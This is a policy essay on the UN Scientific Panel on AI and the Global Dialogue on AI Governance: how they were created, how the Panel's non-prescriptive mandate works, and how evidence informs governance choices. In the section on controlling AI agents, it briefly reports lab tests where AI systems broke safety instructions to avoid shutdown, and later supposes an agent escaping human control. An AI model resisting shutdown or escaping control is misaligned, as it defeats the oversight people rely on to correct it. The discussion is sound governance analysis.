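# The UN Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance: why they were paired and how they divide evidence from direction

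## How the UN Panel and Dialogue came about

The United Nations General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (the Panel) and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance (the Dialogue) in a single resolution on 26 August 2025. The Panel is a group of 40 experts who report each year on what research shows about the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI. It presents its report at the Dialogue, a yearly meeting where governments discuss AI governance with companies, researchers, civil-society groups and international organisations.

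The pairing separates the job of saying what is known about AI from the job of saying what to do about it. The Assembly gave the first job to the Panel's experts and barred them from prescribing policy. It gave the second to the Dialogue, though in a weak form, because the Dialogue cannot pass rules. The United Nations' *FAQ* on the Panel describes neither body as a regulator or an enforcer.

The Panel writes an assessment, which is a structured judgement of existing research, including its gaps and the points on which researchers disagree. Its members run no new experiments for it. A science-policy interface is the set of institutions and procedures that carry research to decision-makers and carry decision-makers' questions back to researchers. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments, is a familiar example. In AI, the hardest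 systems to assess are frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time, because the companies that build them hold much of the relevant information.

The UN General Assembly, in which all 193 member states sit, founded the Panel and the Dialogue with resolution 79/325, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025). The Assembly can use a resolution to set up UN bodies and give tasks to the Secretary-General, but not to oblige states to change their laws or conduct. It asks very little of states in this one. It "encourages" them, along with companies, foundations and other donors, to support the two bodies through voluntary contributions, for instance by paying for participants from developing countries to travel.

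### The Advisory Body's proposal

The plan for a linked panel and dialogue came from the High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence, which UN Secretary-General António Guterres convened for twelve months from 26 October 2023. By the UN's count, the body had 39 members from 33 countries, selected from over 2,000 nominations and serving in their personal capacity. Its final report, *Governing AI for Humanity* (September 2024), rests on a majority consensus, so no member had to endorse every point.

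The Advisory Body saw a gap in knowledge and a gap in representation. Companies with expensive AI laboratories knew things about the technology that the rest of the world did not. Across seven prominent AI governance initiatives outside the UN, seven countries took part in every one and 118, mostly in the global South, took part in none. A scientific panel was meant to address the knowledge gap, and an inclusive policy dialogue was meant to address the representation gap.

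Under this plan, the panel would publish an annual report on capabilities, opportunities, risks and uncertainties. It would also publish a quarterly research digest on areas where AI could help achieve the Sustainable Development Goals, the UN's 17 development targets for 2030, and ad hoc reports on emerging issues, in particular new risks or "significant gaps in the governance landscape".

The dialogue would meet twice a year, and the Advisory Body suggested that one meeting could focus more on opportunities and the other more on risks. Participants would share good practice, seek common understandings on implementing governance measures, and discuss the panel's reports "as appropriate". They would also voluntarily share significant AI incidents that had stretched or exceeded state agencies' capacity to respond. The Advisory Body compared the relationship between the panel and the dialogue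 to that between the IPCC and the UN Climate Change Conference.

Governments adopted a slimmer version of the Advisory Body's proposal. They kept the annual report but replaced the quarterly digests and ad hoc reports with thematic briefs, which the Panel may write as it "deems necessary", on no fixed schedule. The Dialogue meets once a year for up to two days, and its purposes do not include sharing incidents. This schedule is a real drawback for a technology that changes within months, because a finding that comes out just after one Dialogue may wait most of a year for the next, even if the Panel publishes a brief in between. The adopted link between the two bodies is tighter in one respect, because the Assembly made presenting the annual report a fixed part of every Dialogue session, whereas the Advisory Body had proposed discussing the panel's reports where appropriate.

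### From the Global Digital Compact to a draft

On 22 September 2024, the same month as the Advisory Body's report, the General Assembly adopted the Global Digital Compact, an agreement on digital cooperation annexed to a broader text called the Pact for the Future. The relevant paragraph, which ITU's *Objective 5. Enhance international governance of artificial intelligence* reproduces, commits governments to establish a panel that promotes scientific understanding through "evidence-based impact, risk and opportunity assessments". It also commits them to initiate a dialogue that involves governments and all relevant stakeholders. (ITU is the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency.)

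The two bodies had been agreed, but how they would work still had to be negotiated. The President of the General Assembly put the UN ambassadors of Costa Rica and Spain in charge of that negotiation, according to Digital Watch's *Co-facilitators appointed to lead GDC-related process on defining AI Scientific Panel*. The United Nations' *AI Panel and Dialogue* lists a first consultation on 17 January 2025, a paper of possible elements on 28 February, a first full text (the "zero draft") on 19 March, and four revisions between 15 May and 17 July.

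The Panel's design changed during drafting. The zero draft had two committees. The Secretary-General would appoint one, made up of 20 experts, to oversee all outputs, and the Assembly would elect the other, made up of 40 advisers. The first revision merged these into one body of 40 with an independent appointment committee. From the second revision on, the Secretary-General proposes a list of members and the Assembly appoints them. The civil-society organisation Global Partners Digital (2025) criticised this change as more state-centred.

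### How the drafts changed the link between evidence and direction

In the early texts, each body was to inform the other's work. The United Nations' *Elements Paper for the terms of reference and modalities* (2025) proposed that the Panel publish its reports ahead of the Dialogue, and that the Dialogue could suggest areas for the Panel to assess. The zero draft went further and required the Dialogue's chairs to inform the Panel's chairs of participants' relevant suggestions. ICC (2025), the International Chamber of Commerce, welcomed the idea that the bodies would "work in tandem". The technology industry association CCIA (2025) wanted the Dialogue's chairs, in turn, to choose topics based on the Panel's recommendations.

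In the first revision, negotiators kept the duty to pass on suggestions and added another channel for input to the Panel. *Revised draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI and Global Dialogue* (2025), from the civil-society digital policy project CADE, describes a new "Plenary on AI" under the General Assembly that would meet twice a year, discuss the Panel's work and give it input. Three weeks later, the second revision, the United Nations' *Terms of Reference and Modalities for the Establishment and Functioning* of 4 June 2025, dropped both channels. Under that draft, the Panel presents its report at the Dialogue, but the Dialogue has no formal way to send input back.

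Under the adopted terms, the remaining formal route back to the Panel is a session of the General Assembly, a body of states, where the Panel gives an update and hears views. Early drafts set this at once a year, and later ones at up to twice. The Dialogue, where companies, researchers and civil society are guaranteed a seat, has no such route. Its chairs may pass suggestions to the Panel informally, which the founding resolution neither forbids nor requires. CCIA's idea was not adopted, and the chairs choose the main topics with no reference to the Panel.

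A second change limited the Panel to informing decisions without recommending them. The first revision called for a "policy-relevant" annual report. The second changed this to "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", and the phrase stayed. The Panel's research role had already narrowed. The Elements Paper proposed that the Panel scan the horizon, give early warnings and initiate "targeted research on capacity-building gaps", but from the first revision on, its task was to synthesise and analyse existing research. ICC and CCIA had both asked for something like this in their comments on the zero draft, although there is no evidence that their comments caused the change. The founding resolution does not mention early warning, but the UN's FAQ still describes the Panel as an early-warning system.

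The longest-running change concerned what governments themselves would produce. Under the first revision, the General Assembly would adopt a declaration on AI governance. The second replaced the declaration with a chapter on AI in the high-level review of the Global Digital Compact, due in 2027. In the third, published on 24 June, governments would work towards a separate Assembly resolution on AI governance before that review. CADE's *UNGA adopts terms of reference for AI Scientific Panel and Global Dialogue* (2025) calls this a contentious point in the talks. The fourth, issued on 17 July, returned to a declaration, this time one that governments would negotiate and stakeholders could endorse.

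The co-facilitators, Chan Valverde and Gómez Hernández (2025), put that text under a silence procedure, meaning it would count as agreed unless a state objected by 1 p.m. the next day. At least one state apparently objected, since the United Nations' *Letter from the President of the General Assembly on Draft resolution* (2025) came with a fifth revision dated 1 August as well as the final draft.

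The final text omits the declaration. Instead, the chairs of the second Dialogue are to hold "intergovernmental consultations to agree on common understandings on priority areas" for international AI governance, as an input to the 2027 review. Stakeholders may contribute, but the agreement is among governments. The founding resolution does not specify what form these understandings should take or what happens if the consultations produce none. It therefore sets a firm limit on the Panel giving direction, while its mandate for the Dialogue to do so is fairly weak.

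The Assembly adopted the resolution without a vote, but states wanted different things from it. The United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation* records some of these differences. Iraq, speaking for the Group of 77 and China, a coalition of developing countries, warned against reading the group's "considerable flexibility" in the talks as a retreat from its priorities, above all help with building AI capacity and a meaningful part in AI processes. Denmark, speaking for the European Union, stressed the Panel's scientific independence and the role of stakeholders in the Dialogue.

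### The adopted terms

| | Panel | Dialogue |
|---|---|---|
| Members or participants | 40 experts in their personal capacity, for three years; at most two of the same nationality or affiliation; no UN employees | Governments and all relevant stakeholders |
| Output | Assessments of existing research on opportunities, risks and impacts | Discussion of international cooperation, good practice and governance |
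| Frequency | One report a year; updates to the General Assembly up to twice a year | Once a year for up to two days, alternating between Geneva and New York |
| Chairs | Two Co-Chairs whom the members elect, one from a developed and one from a developing country; up to three Vice-Chairs | Two Co-Chairs whom the President of the General Assembly appoints, one from a developed and one from a developing country |
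| Product | A policy-relevant but non-prescriptive summary report, with thematic briefs where the Panel sees a need | A Co-Chairs' summary of each session; common understandings, which the chairs of the second Dialogue must seek |

The Co-Chairs write their own summary of a session, and governments do not negotiate its wording. Support for both bodies must come from existing UN resources and any donor contributions. The arrangement could also be revised soon. Up to the second revision of the draft, negotiators had planned a firm review of both bodies in 2027. The founding resolution provides only that the Assembly "may" consider and decide on the continuation of their terms during the review of the Compact.

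### Limits of scope

Both bodies deal only with civilian AI. The Advisory Body had imagined a wider scope. In a footnote, it listed the UN's disarmament office among the agencies that could brief the dialogue, on regulating AI in military systems. The second revision introduced the non-military limit in a remark about the Compact. By the fourth revision, the limit applied to the activities of the Panel and the Dialogue themselves, as it does in the preamble of the founding resolution.

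The Panel's non-military limit is hard to apply to dual-use AI, meaning systems with both civilian and military uses. A model that finds flaws in software can help a hospital protect its network or help an army attack one. Global Partners Digital warned in June 2025 that the limit risked excluding many such systems. The founding resolution gives no test for deciding which of them the Panel may assess. On a natural reading, the Panel can assess what such a model can do and what harm criminals could cause with it, but not its use by armed forces. The Panel will have to work out the exact boundary in practice.

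Safety has a modest place on the Dialogue's agenda. The UN General Assembly listed seven themes:

- safe, secure and trustworthy AI systems
- gaps in capacity, including access to computing power and skills in developing countries
- social, economic, ethical, cultural, linguistic and technical implications
- the compatibility of different governance approaches
- human rights
- transparency, accountability and human oversight
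- open-source software, open data and open AI models, which negotiators added in the third revision

The overall aim stated above the list of seven themes is to help AI serve the Sustainable Development Goals and to close digital divides between and within countries. The resolution does not use the term "frontier AI", but the list is open-ended and the oversight theme also bears on safety, so the chairs could give the subject more time. The Panel has more freedom to address it, because its mandate covers risks in general and is not limited to the seven themes. It could bring findings on frontier systems to a Dialogue whose governments came mainly to talk about access and capacity.

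### From adoption to the second Dialogue

The dates up to March 2026 come from the UN's FAQ, and the later ones from the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*.

- 25 September 2025: the UN formally launches the Dialogue in New York. On the same day it opens a call for Panel candidates, which runs until 31 October and draws more than 2,600 applications from over 140 countries.
- February 2026: the General Assembly votes to appoint the 40 members of the Panel. Minkara, writing for the UN Information Center in Washington, gives their term as 12 February 2026 to 11 February 2029.
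- 3 March 2026: the Panel holds its first meeting and elects as Co-Chairs Yoshua Bengio of Canada, a computer scientist and Turing Award winner, and Maria Ressa of the Philippines, a journalist and Nobel Peace Prize laureate.
- 6–7 July 2026: the first Dialogue takes place in Geneva, with delegations from 163 countries. On the opening day the Panel presents a Preliminary Report, four months after its first meeting.
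- 16 October 2026: the President of the General Assembly appoints the UN ambassadors of Saint Kitts and Nevis and the Republic of Korea, Mutryce Agatha Williams and Jihoon Cha, as Co-Chairs of the second Dialogue. The search for common understandings falls to them.
- 3–4 May 2027: the second Dialogue meets in New York, back-to-back with the UN's forum on science, technology and innovation for the Sustainable Development Goals. The Panel's next annual report is due to inform it.

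## Why evidence alone does not settle policy

The argument for pairing a panel with a forum has five steps. Governments can agree on the evidence and still want different policies. Scientists have no authority to choose among those policies on governments' behalf. A panel that chose anyway would lose trust as a judge of evidence. A forum with no shared assessment would argue over facts, or take its facts from companies and the best-equipped states. Finally, one body doing both jobs would do each worse. The first step is the most certain and the last is the least.

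### Same findings, different policies

To illustrate the first step, suppose the Panel concludes that a certain class of AI system has a 1–5% chance each year of causing a country a $100 billion loss. Governments A and B both accept this. Each country's expected loss, which is the loss multiplied by its probability, is then $1–5 billion a year. Either government can remove its own risk for a year by pausing the systems. The pause would cost A $2 billion and B $4 billion, because B's economy depends more on the systems.

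| Yearly chance the government plans for | Expected loss | A (pause costs $2 billion) | B (pause costs $4 billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% (lower end) | $1 billion | does not pause | does not pause |
| 3% (midpoint) | $3 billion | pauses | does not pause |
| 5% (upper end) | $5 billion | pauses | pauses |

At the midpoint of the range, pausing costs A $2 billion and avoids an expected loss of $3 billion, so A pauses. Pausing would cost B $4 billion to avoid the same loss, so B carries on. Neither has misread the evidence. If B then decides to plan for the upper end of the range, its expected loss rises to $5 billion and it pauses too, because it has become more cautious and not because it has learned anything new about the systems.

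The cost of a pause is a fact about each country, but a thorough assessment could use it to work out the right answer for A and for B only after each government had decided which part of the range to plan for and which losses to count, including losses in other countries. Research can inform those decisions, but governments have to make them. The example also assumes that each country controls its own risk. If B's systems can cause losses in A, a pause in A alone does little to protect A. A then needs an agreement with B about whether B pauses and who pays, which no assessment can produce.

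Evidence does settle some cases. A breaks even at a 2% chance and B at 4%. Both would pause if research moved the whole range above 4%, and neither would if it moved the whole range below 2%. But if better evidence puts the range between 2% and 4%, it can make the disagreement firmer. With a range of 2.5–3.5%, A pauses and B does not, whichever end they plan for.

Participants in the Dialogue have different aims. Compare the Cloud's *UN launches global AI governance dialogue, giving developing nations equal standing* reports that in more than 1,500 written submissions gathered before the first Dialogue, governments put capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first. Because this compares governments with other groups, it is only indirect evidence of differences among governments. There is more direct evidence from after the Geneva meeting, where delegations already had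 the Panel's first report. The Co-Chairs wrote that views still differed on the "scope, priorities and institutional forms of AI governance", according to the Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026).

None of this means that governments should wait for clearer evidence. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report* explains that policymakers need evidence to govern AI well, but that by the time the evidence is clear, it may be too late to act. In the example, each year that A waits for a narrower range costs it a net $1 billion, if 3% is about right. When the Panel launched its report, Guterres similarly told governments "do not wait" (UN News, 2026).

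### Who may choose, and who keeps trust

The second step is about authority. The Panel's members are not accountable to voters, and they would not have to raise the $4 billion for B's pause or explain a $100 billion loss to the people who suffered it.

Governments leave some choices to experts, and many let a central bank set interest rates. But politicians usually set the goal first, such as an inflation target, and can change the law if they dislike the results. UN member states have set no comparable goal for AI risk, so a panel that applied a safety threshold today would have to set that threshold itself. The United Nations Foundation's *Multilateral AI Diplomacy* (2026) summarizes a February 2026 meeting in New York at which diplomats, officials and experts described the lack of shared definitions of harm and of safety thresholds as a major gap.

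A better objection is that recommending is not the same as choosing, since a government can ignore a recommendation. The UN's earlier Advisory Body had no power over governments either, yet it made many recommendations. Guterres told the Panel at its first meeting that the Advisory Body's work was "policy-oriented" and the Panel's was scientific (United Nations, *Amid Rising Global Tensions, Secretary-General Urges Trusted Scientific Guidance on Artificial Intelligence*). The Panel's lack of authority therefore explains only why it cannot bind anyone. The argument needs its third step, about trust, to explain why the Panel may not advise.

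People who dislike a recommendation may start to look for bias in the evidence behind it. The Knight Foundation's *“Defactionalizing” Science* offers fairly weak support for this concern. It reports that 60% of Americans think scientists should take an active role in policy debates. The share is 73% among Democrats, but 56% of Republicans want scientists to establish the facts and stay out. A panel that gave policy advice would please one part of such an audience and put off another, which is awkward for a body that needs the confidence of 193 states. The support is weak because the figures come from one country and show which role people want scientists to play, not whether people stop believing scientists who play a different one.

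Expert panels in medicine regularly recommend treatments. *Developing Evidence to Decision Frameworks and an Interactive Evidence to Decision Tool* presents a method for doing this openly, in which the panel lays out its criteria, its evidence and the reason for each judgement so that people elsewhere can reconsider the conclusion for their own setting. Doctors and patients mostly share the aim of better health, but governments at the UN do not share an aim on AI, so a recommendation to them is more likely to look like somebody else's preference.

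A panel that is anxious not to prescribe policy could blur a finding simply because its policy implication is obvious. Participants at the New York meeting warned against both over-claiming, meaning false certainty, and under-claiming, where uncertainty leads to paralysis. Staying silent on policy also does not make a panel neutral. McNeil (2026), in *UN Scientific Panel Warns of AI Concentration, But UN’s Vision Entrenches It*, argues that deciding what counts as a risk or an opportunity is already political. The rule against prescribing removes one source of distrust, probably the most visible one, but leaves others.

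### A forum without shared facts

Without the Panel, the Dialogue might resemble today's AI policymaking, which Finlay (2026), in *AI Will Affect Everyone's Future. Its Governance Can't Belong to a Few*, compares to regulating road safety without crash tests or an agreed definition of a car. Finlay, who heads the non-profit Partnership on AI and co-led the safety session in Geneva, complains that policymakers have few verified measurements and little transparency. According to the Panel's press release, quoted in Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026), the available sources also often conflict and do not necessarily reflect local realities.

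A state with its own AI testing institute can check at least some of a company's claims, but a small delegation has to decide whom to believe and has few good options. According to a United Nations Foundation summary, only around 2% of AI research originates in Africa. Industry pays for much of the research done elsewhere, and Tony Oweke argues in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* (2026) that this funding steers research towards commercial uses and away from effects on society.

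But the Panel draws on the same research, so if companies produce most of the evidence on frontier systems, the Panel inherits its gaps. Oweke also points out that four of the 40 members have their main jobs at large US technology firms. The UN General Assembly tried to limit the risk from such ties by requiring candidates to disclose conflicts of interest and members to keep those disclosures current.

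The Panel can help with the first problem by giving every delegation the same guide to reading the evidence, including who produced a result, whether anyone independent has repeated it and what the companies have not published. It cannot create the missing data, because it only synthesises existing research. It therefore cannot supply the additional independent evaluation and data from real-world use that, as *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Wyckoff, 2026) reports, participants in a Brookings Institution discussion of the summer's AI summits wanted.

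The Dialogue could also have used an assessment from elsewhere. Finlay mentions a UK-funded report on AI safety, a statement of research priorities from Singapore and a forthcoming report on the Global South. She thinks these efforts have developed largely separately. A UN panel also has a political advantage because the General Assembly appointed its members, so a delegation cannot easily dismiss its findings as another country's report.

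### Credibility, salience and legitimacy

Researchers have studied the tension between keeping scientists independent and making their work useful, though mostly in environmental policy. Cash, Clark and colleagues (2003), in *Knowledge systems for sustainable development*, asked what makes science influence decisions about sustainable development. As they put it in *Knowledge systems for sustainable development*, such efforts are "more likely to be effective" when the information has more of three qualities at once:

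- Credibility: users judge the science plausible and technically sound.
- Salience: the information bears on a decision that users face, and it arrives in time.
- Legitimacy: users regard the process as fair, unbiased and attentive to their concerns.

Each audience judges all three for itself, so a report can be credible to a ministry but not to the farmers the ministry regulates. An assessment also has to reach some minimum on each. The Global Biodiversity Assessment of the 1990s fell short on salience. Its main intended audience, the parties to the UN biodiversity treaty, had little interest in the questions the assessors asked and largely ignored the result.

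That example comes from *Salience, Credibility, Legitimacy and Boundaries*, the 2002 working paper behind the article, in which Cash, Clark and colleagues also set out their evidence. They reviewed earlier research, held workshops with practitioners and did original case studies in four fields: groundwater in the US Great Plains, El Niño forecasts in the Pacific and southern Africa, crop breeding at an international maize and wheat centre, and fisheries in the North Atlantic. *Volcano alert level systems*, a later paper, puts the number of case studies behind the 2003 article at more than 30. This evidence is a decent base for a general pattern but a weaker guide to AI, because none of the four fields involves a technology that a few private companies develop largely out of public view.

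Raising one quality can lower another. In conventional crop breeding, scientists kept farmers out of field trials so the trials stayed standardised. This protected the credibility of the research, but the crops lacked the taste and storage qualities farmers wanted and did not suit local conditions. Canada's Atlantic fisheries had the opposite problem, because the committee that assessed fish stocks worked very closely with the government's fisheries department. Inshore fishermen distrusted the committee because they thought the department was politicised. Before the northern cod collapsed, the official calculations used catch data from the offshore fleet and could not include the falling catches inshore crews were seeing.

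The negotiators who designed the UN Panel faced the same trade-off. Oweke, who represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in UN talks on AI, recalls in his article for the Council on Foreign Relations that the bloc wanted a loose channel through which governments could guide the Panel, and a larger say in nominating experts. Countries of the Global North opposed any channel for government influence. The bloc's position would have helped salience and legitimacy but somewhat weakened credibility, while the northern position would have done the opposite. The Panel is independent in its scientific work, which is closer to the northern position.

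Improving one of these qualities does not always weaken the others. Canada later opened its stock assessments to a wider group, and early interviews suggested that both legitimacy and credibility improved. Cash and colleagues found no formula for balancing the qualities.

The UN design relies on the Panel mainly for credibility, but the Panel also needs some legitimacy of its own, so its membership has to balance regions and include developing countries. The Dialogue is mainly meant to supply legitimacy. More than 1,000 stakeholder organisations took part in the first one, by CADE's count, and more than half of the written suggestions beforehand came from Asia and Africa, according to the Global Network Initiative's *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. Salience depends on both bodies, because governments have to explain which decisions they face and the Panel has to answer in time.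 It looks like the weakest of the three because the founding resolution gives the Dialogue no formal way to send questions to the Panel.

The groundwater study shows why that matters. In southwest Nebraska, farmers and state managers chose the questions for a model of the aquifer, such as how a cap on pumping would affect the rate of depletion. Scientists built the model and kept control of peer review. A local water manager and a county farm adviser, each answerable to more than one side, carried questions and results between the groups in a process that began in the 1970s. In parts of Texas, nobody played that role. By the late 1990s, water managers there were ready to restrict pumping, but they lacked the evidence to convince local people or to pick the best rule.

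The Texas managers more or less had a forum without an assessment, so their experience supports the fourth step. Nebraska only partly supports the UN's design, because its farmers and scientists had separate roles but were also in constant contact. The UN has set up the separate roles much more clearly than the contact.

### One body or two

Whether a single body would do worse depends on the kind of body. The simplest is a scientific panel with no forum attached. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025) proposes something close to this, with a large machine-learning conference leading a process modelled on the IPCC's. Researchers could begin without waiting for a UN negotiation, publish when they were ready and keep governments from influencing the text. But governments would have no particular reason to read the result, and the Global Biodiversity Assessment shows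 the risk that they would ignore it. The paper also describes the IPCC's reports as closely tied to high-level climate policy, which counts against a panel with no forum.

A forum alone would be cheaper and could meet without waiting for a report. Some of the Dialogue's work would suffer very little, since governments do not need a global assessment to compare their experience of a new law, and donors do not need one to arrange access to computing power. Discussions of safety would suffer most, because delegates would have to judge claims about systems that few of them can test.

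The fifth step is hardest to defend when the alternative is a single body of experts that both assesses the evidence and makes recommendations, as the Advisory Body did. It finished its final report in under a year and made clear exactly what it wanted done. A panel and a dialogue working in turn are slower, and no one in the arrangement is responsible for turning findings into proposals.

Still, a mixed body might not last. Suppose, in the invented example, that it estimated the risk at 3% and recommended a pause. B would then face pressure to spend $4 billion to avoid an expected loss of $3 billion, which would give it a motive to attack the estimate. If the body advised against a pause, A would have that motive. The following year, both would have to accept a new estimate from the same experts. The Advisory Body avoided this problem because it was temporary and mostly recommended new institutions,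 not costly restrictions, but a standing body that reports every year would face it.

Many mixed designs also divide labour. *Scientific Advisory Committees at the World Health Organization* examines expert committees using almost the same three qualities as Cash and colleagues. Scientists on these committees agree on the state of knowledge, decision-makers decide whether to accept it, and WHO staff work between the two. This division sits inside one organisation, where the two sides can talk every week.

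Another option is to keep both UN bodies and give the Panel more to do. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) recommends that the Panel take a guiding and coordinating role and lead international efforts to explain AI science to the public. Better public communication could draw more attention to the Panel's work. But the paper ties this role to building a consensus around "People-Centered and AI for Good", and a panel that promotes a slogan, even an appealing one, loses some of its standing as a neutral judge.

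The Panel can provide some of a mixed body's clarity without recommending anything. In the example, it could report that a pause is worthwhile for any country where it costs less than $3 billion, or less than $5 billion if the country plans for the upper end. Each government could then work out its own answer. Delay is harder to avoid. If the evidence put the risk above 4%, A and B would both want to pause, and a forum would have no conflict of aims to work through. A body free to make recommendations could immediately advise both to pause, whereas under the UN's arrangement a joint response might have to wait for the next Dialogue.

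## Where evidence ends and direction begins

When António Guterres opened the first Dialogue in Geneva on 6 July 2026, he said the Panel would "give us the evidence" and the Dialogue "must now give the world direction", according to the automatic transcript in United Nations' *Setting the Scene*. At the start of the session on safety the next day, Rebecca Finlay of the Partnership on AI said, "The panel provides the evidence, the dialogue provides the direction" (United Nations' *Thematic discussion 3*).

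Evidence here means statements about what researchers know, how well they know it and what would follow from a given choice. Direction means statements about which aims to pursue, which risks to accept and what governments and companies should do. The two are hard to separate when nearly everyone wants the same outcome. If an engineer tells a lorry driver that the bridge ahead will collapse under the load, the driver will take that statement of fact as advice not to cross.

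### What "non-prescriptive" means

In the founding resolution, the UN General Assembly asked for the Panel's summary report to be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" and defined neither term. On an ordinary reading, a finding is policy-relevant if it bears on a decision a government could take, and non-prescriptive if it leaves open which decision to take. In setting this requirement, the Assembly did not mention members' speeches, interviews or other writing.

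In the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026), the Panel words the rule a little differently, describing itself as "policy-relevant but not policy-prescriptive". That leaves it free to tell researchers how to do research. For instance, it writes that evaluators must test the whole deployed system, including its tools and users, not just the model.

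The Panel's two Co-Chairs explained the rule to reporters on 1 July, in the United Nations' *Hybrid briefing by the UN Secretary-General*. Bengio said that truth and preferences are different things, and that mixing them distorts the truth. Ressa said the rule makes the report "usable in Washington and Beijing and Manila". A commentary from Fudan University in Shanghai gives her claim a little support, since it also describes the Panel's task as recording where scientists agree and disagree to provide a basis for policy discussion.

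Ressa added that the Panel gives governments "the evidence and the options". This is a broader job than the one Bengio described, because the Panel also has to think of options and decide which are worth listing.

### Six statements about controlling AI agents

An AI agent is a system that plans and acts towards a goal with little supervision, using tools such as a web browser or a company's software. People control an agent if they can see what it is doing, stop it and, where possible, undo what it did. The first three statements below paraphrase the United Nations report, and the last three are invented.

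| Kind of statement | Example | Under the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Measurement | The length of certain software tasks that leading agents can complete has been doubling every four to seven months. | Allowed |
| Inference | Current oversight methods cannot adequately manage the risk of losing control of agents. | Allowed |
| Projection | If the rate continues, agents will soon complete tasks that take human programmers days or weeks. | Allowed |
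| Conditional | If a person must approve every irreversible action, developers have to build agents that stop and wait before each one. | Disputed |
| Comparison of options | Approval in advance prevents more damage than checking records afterwards, but it slows the work more. | Disputed |
| Recommendation | Governments should require human approval before an agent takes an irreversible action. | Forbidden |

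The measurement comes from one study of software tasks, so it is not direct evidence about control. The inference needs other evidence, such as laboratory tests in which AI systems broke their safety instructions to avoid a shutdown. The Panel could get the inference wrong, but that would be a scientific mistake. The word "adequately" needs care, because an oversight method that fails once in a thousand times may be good enough for booking hotels but far too weak for running a power grid.

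The Panel can make projections because the Assembly asked for assessments of risks, and risks concern the future. This projection applies only "if the rate continues". Bengio told the Dialogue that nobody knows whether progress will continue at the same pace, level off or speed up, although he saw no sign of a slowdown.

The conditional is true or false whether or not anyone wants human approval, which is a good argument for allowing it. But when everybody already accepts the "if", stating the conditional can amount to making a recommendation. At the United Nations briefing, a reporter asked how to fill the gaps in the evidence. Bengio remarked that this was a request for a recommendation, then said that more investment in independent research would help provide the evidence governments need, and that listeners could draw their own conclusions. Few governments would say they want less evidence,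 so his answer was in effect a recommendation to fund research. It still seems acceptable, because the aim is widely shared and he left governments to decide what the research is worth to them.

The Panel has already published a report that compares four ways to develop AI models, from fully proprietary to fully open. A table rates each on how much control outsiders have and how well the developer can limit misuse. Proprietary models give outsiders no control and give the developer the most power to limit misuse, though the Panel considers even that power insufficient. The ratings for more open models are roughly the reverse. The Panel does not say which option is best, so a government that fears dependence on foreign companies and one that fears misuse can reach different conclusions from the same table. Adding a row on cost or market power might also change a reader's mind, so a fair comparison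 needs criteria from people who disagree.

The rule forbids recommendations, but the Panel comes close to making some. In the UN report, it calls agentic AI "a step change that demands action" and writes that "legal incentives are needed" for companies to develop safer systems. It also writes that the most urgent governance shift "required" is from moderating content to regulating the systems that persuade and manipulate people. Ressa described this last point to reporters as the report's "strongest directional claim", which is awkward because the Panel is supposed to leave direction to others. In these sentences the Panel doesn't specify a law or a penalty, but it does tell governments what to aim for, so a strict reader would count them as breaches.

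The Panel could often avoid the problem by stating the aim as a condition. For example, it could write that if a government wants to limit manipulation by AI, rules on how systems target people will do more than rules on individual posts. This wording also makes it easier to ask whether such rules would do more, and the Panel acknowledges that there is little evidence on how well governance instruments work in practice.

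### Choosing what to assess

The Panel concentrates on what it calls the most pressing opportunities and risks. Anna Korhonen, who presented the findings on culture and individual flourishing in Geneva, said her working group had picked four areas that were particularly pressing and where the evidence was "now sufficient for policymaking". This is a reasonable way to choose, but it involves a judgment about what matters, and a group that ranked topics by the worst possible outcome might have chosen others. Whether evidence is sufficient also depends on the policy, since an information campaign needs less evidence than a ban.

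Governments had already made some of the choices. Because the founding resolution excludes military AI, the Panel also leaves out malicious uses of chemical and biological technologies insofar as they concern the military. In *States of Knowledge* (2004), Sheila Jasanoff, a scholar of science and technology, calls this kind of influence co-production, meaning that a society's knowledge and its political order shape each other. The Panel writes that human oversight of AI agents is not yet a measurable requirement. If regulators respond by requiring whatever researchers can measure most easily, those measurements will in turn determine what oversight means in law.

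Companies can influence the evidence through their computing power as well as the research they fund. Finlay's co-chair in the safety session, Paula Bogantes Zamora of Costa Rica, argued that "concentration of infrastructure becomes concentration of evidence". In her view, the countries and companies with the most computing power have more say over which risks researchers measure and which languages they test in. The evidence as a whole could then be skewed even if each finding is accurate.

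Jasanoff's theory still allows scientific findings to be true or false regardless of politics. For example, whether an agent ignored an instruction to stop does not depend on who paid for the test. The theory gives little help in deciding which of the six statements to allow, but it is a good reason for the Panel to publish how it chose its topics and what it left out.

### How much evidence justifies a warning

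Suppose researchers have some evidence, but no proof, that a type of AI agent will escape human control. If the Panel warns governments and the agent turns out to be controllable, they may restrict a useful product, but if it says nothing and the agent does escape, people may be unprotected. Philosophers call the chance of such errors inductive risk, because any conclusion drawn from limited evidence carries it.

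The philosopher Richard Rudner argued in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953) that evidence never completely proves a hypothesis, so a scientist who accepts one has to decide that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it has to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. Rudner wanted much stronger evidence that a drug contained no lethal dose of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles had no defects.

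The decision to issue a warning depends on values as well as evidence. Let *p* be the probability that the danger is real, *F* the harm from a false alarm and *M* the harm from missing a real danger. The expected harm is (1 − *p*) × *F* from warning and *p* × *M* from staying silent, so warning is better when *p* is greater than *F* / (*F* + *M*). If the two errors are equally bad, the threshold is 50%. If missing the danger is nine times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold falls to 10%. Two experts who both put the probability of danger at 20% could therefore disagree about whether to issue a warning because they weigh the two errors differently, and rereading the same studies would not resolve their disagreement.

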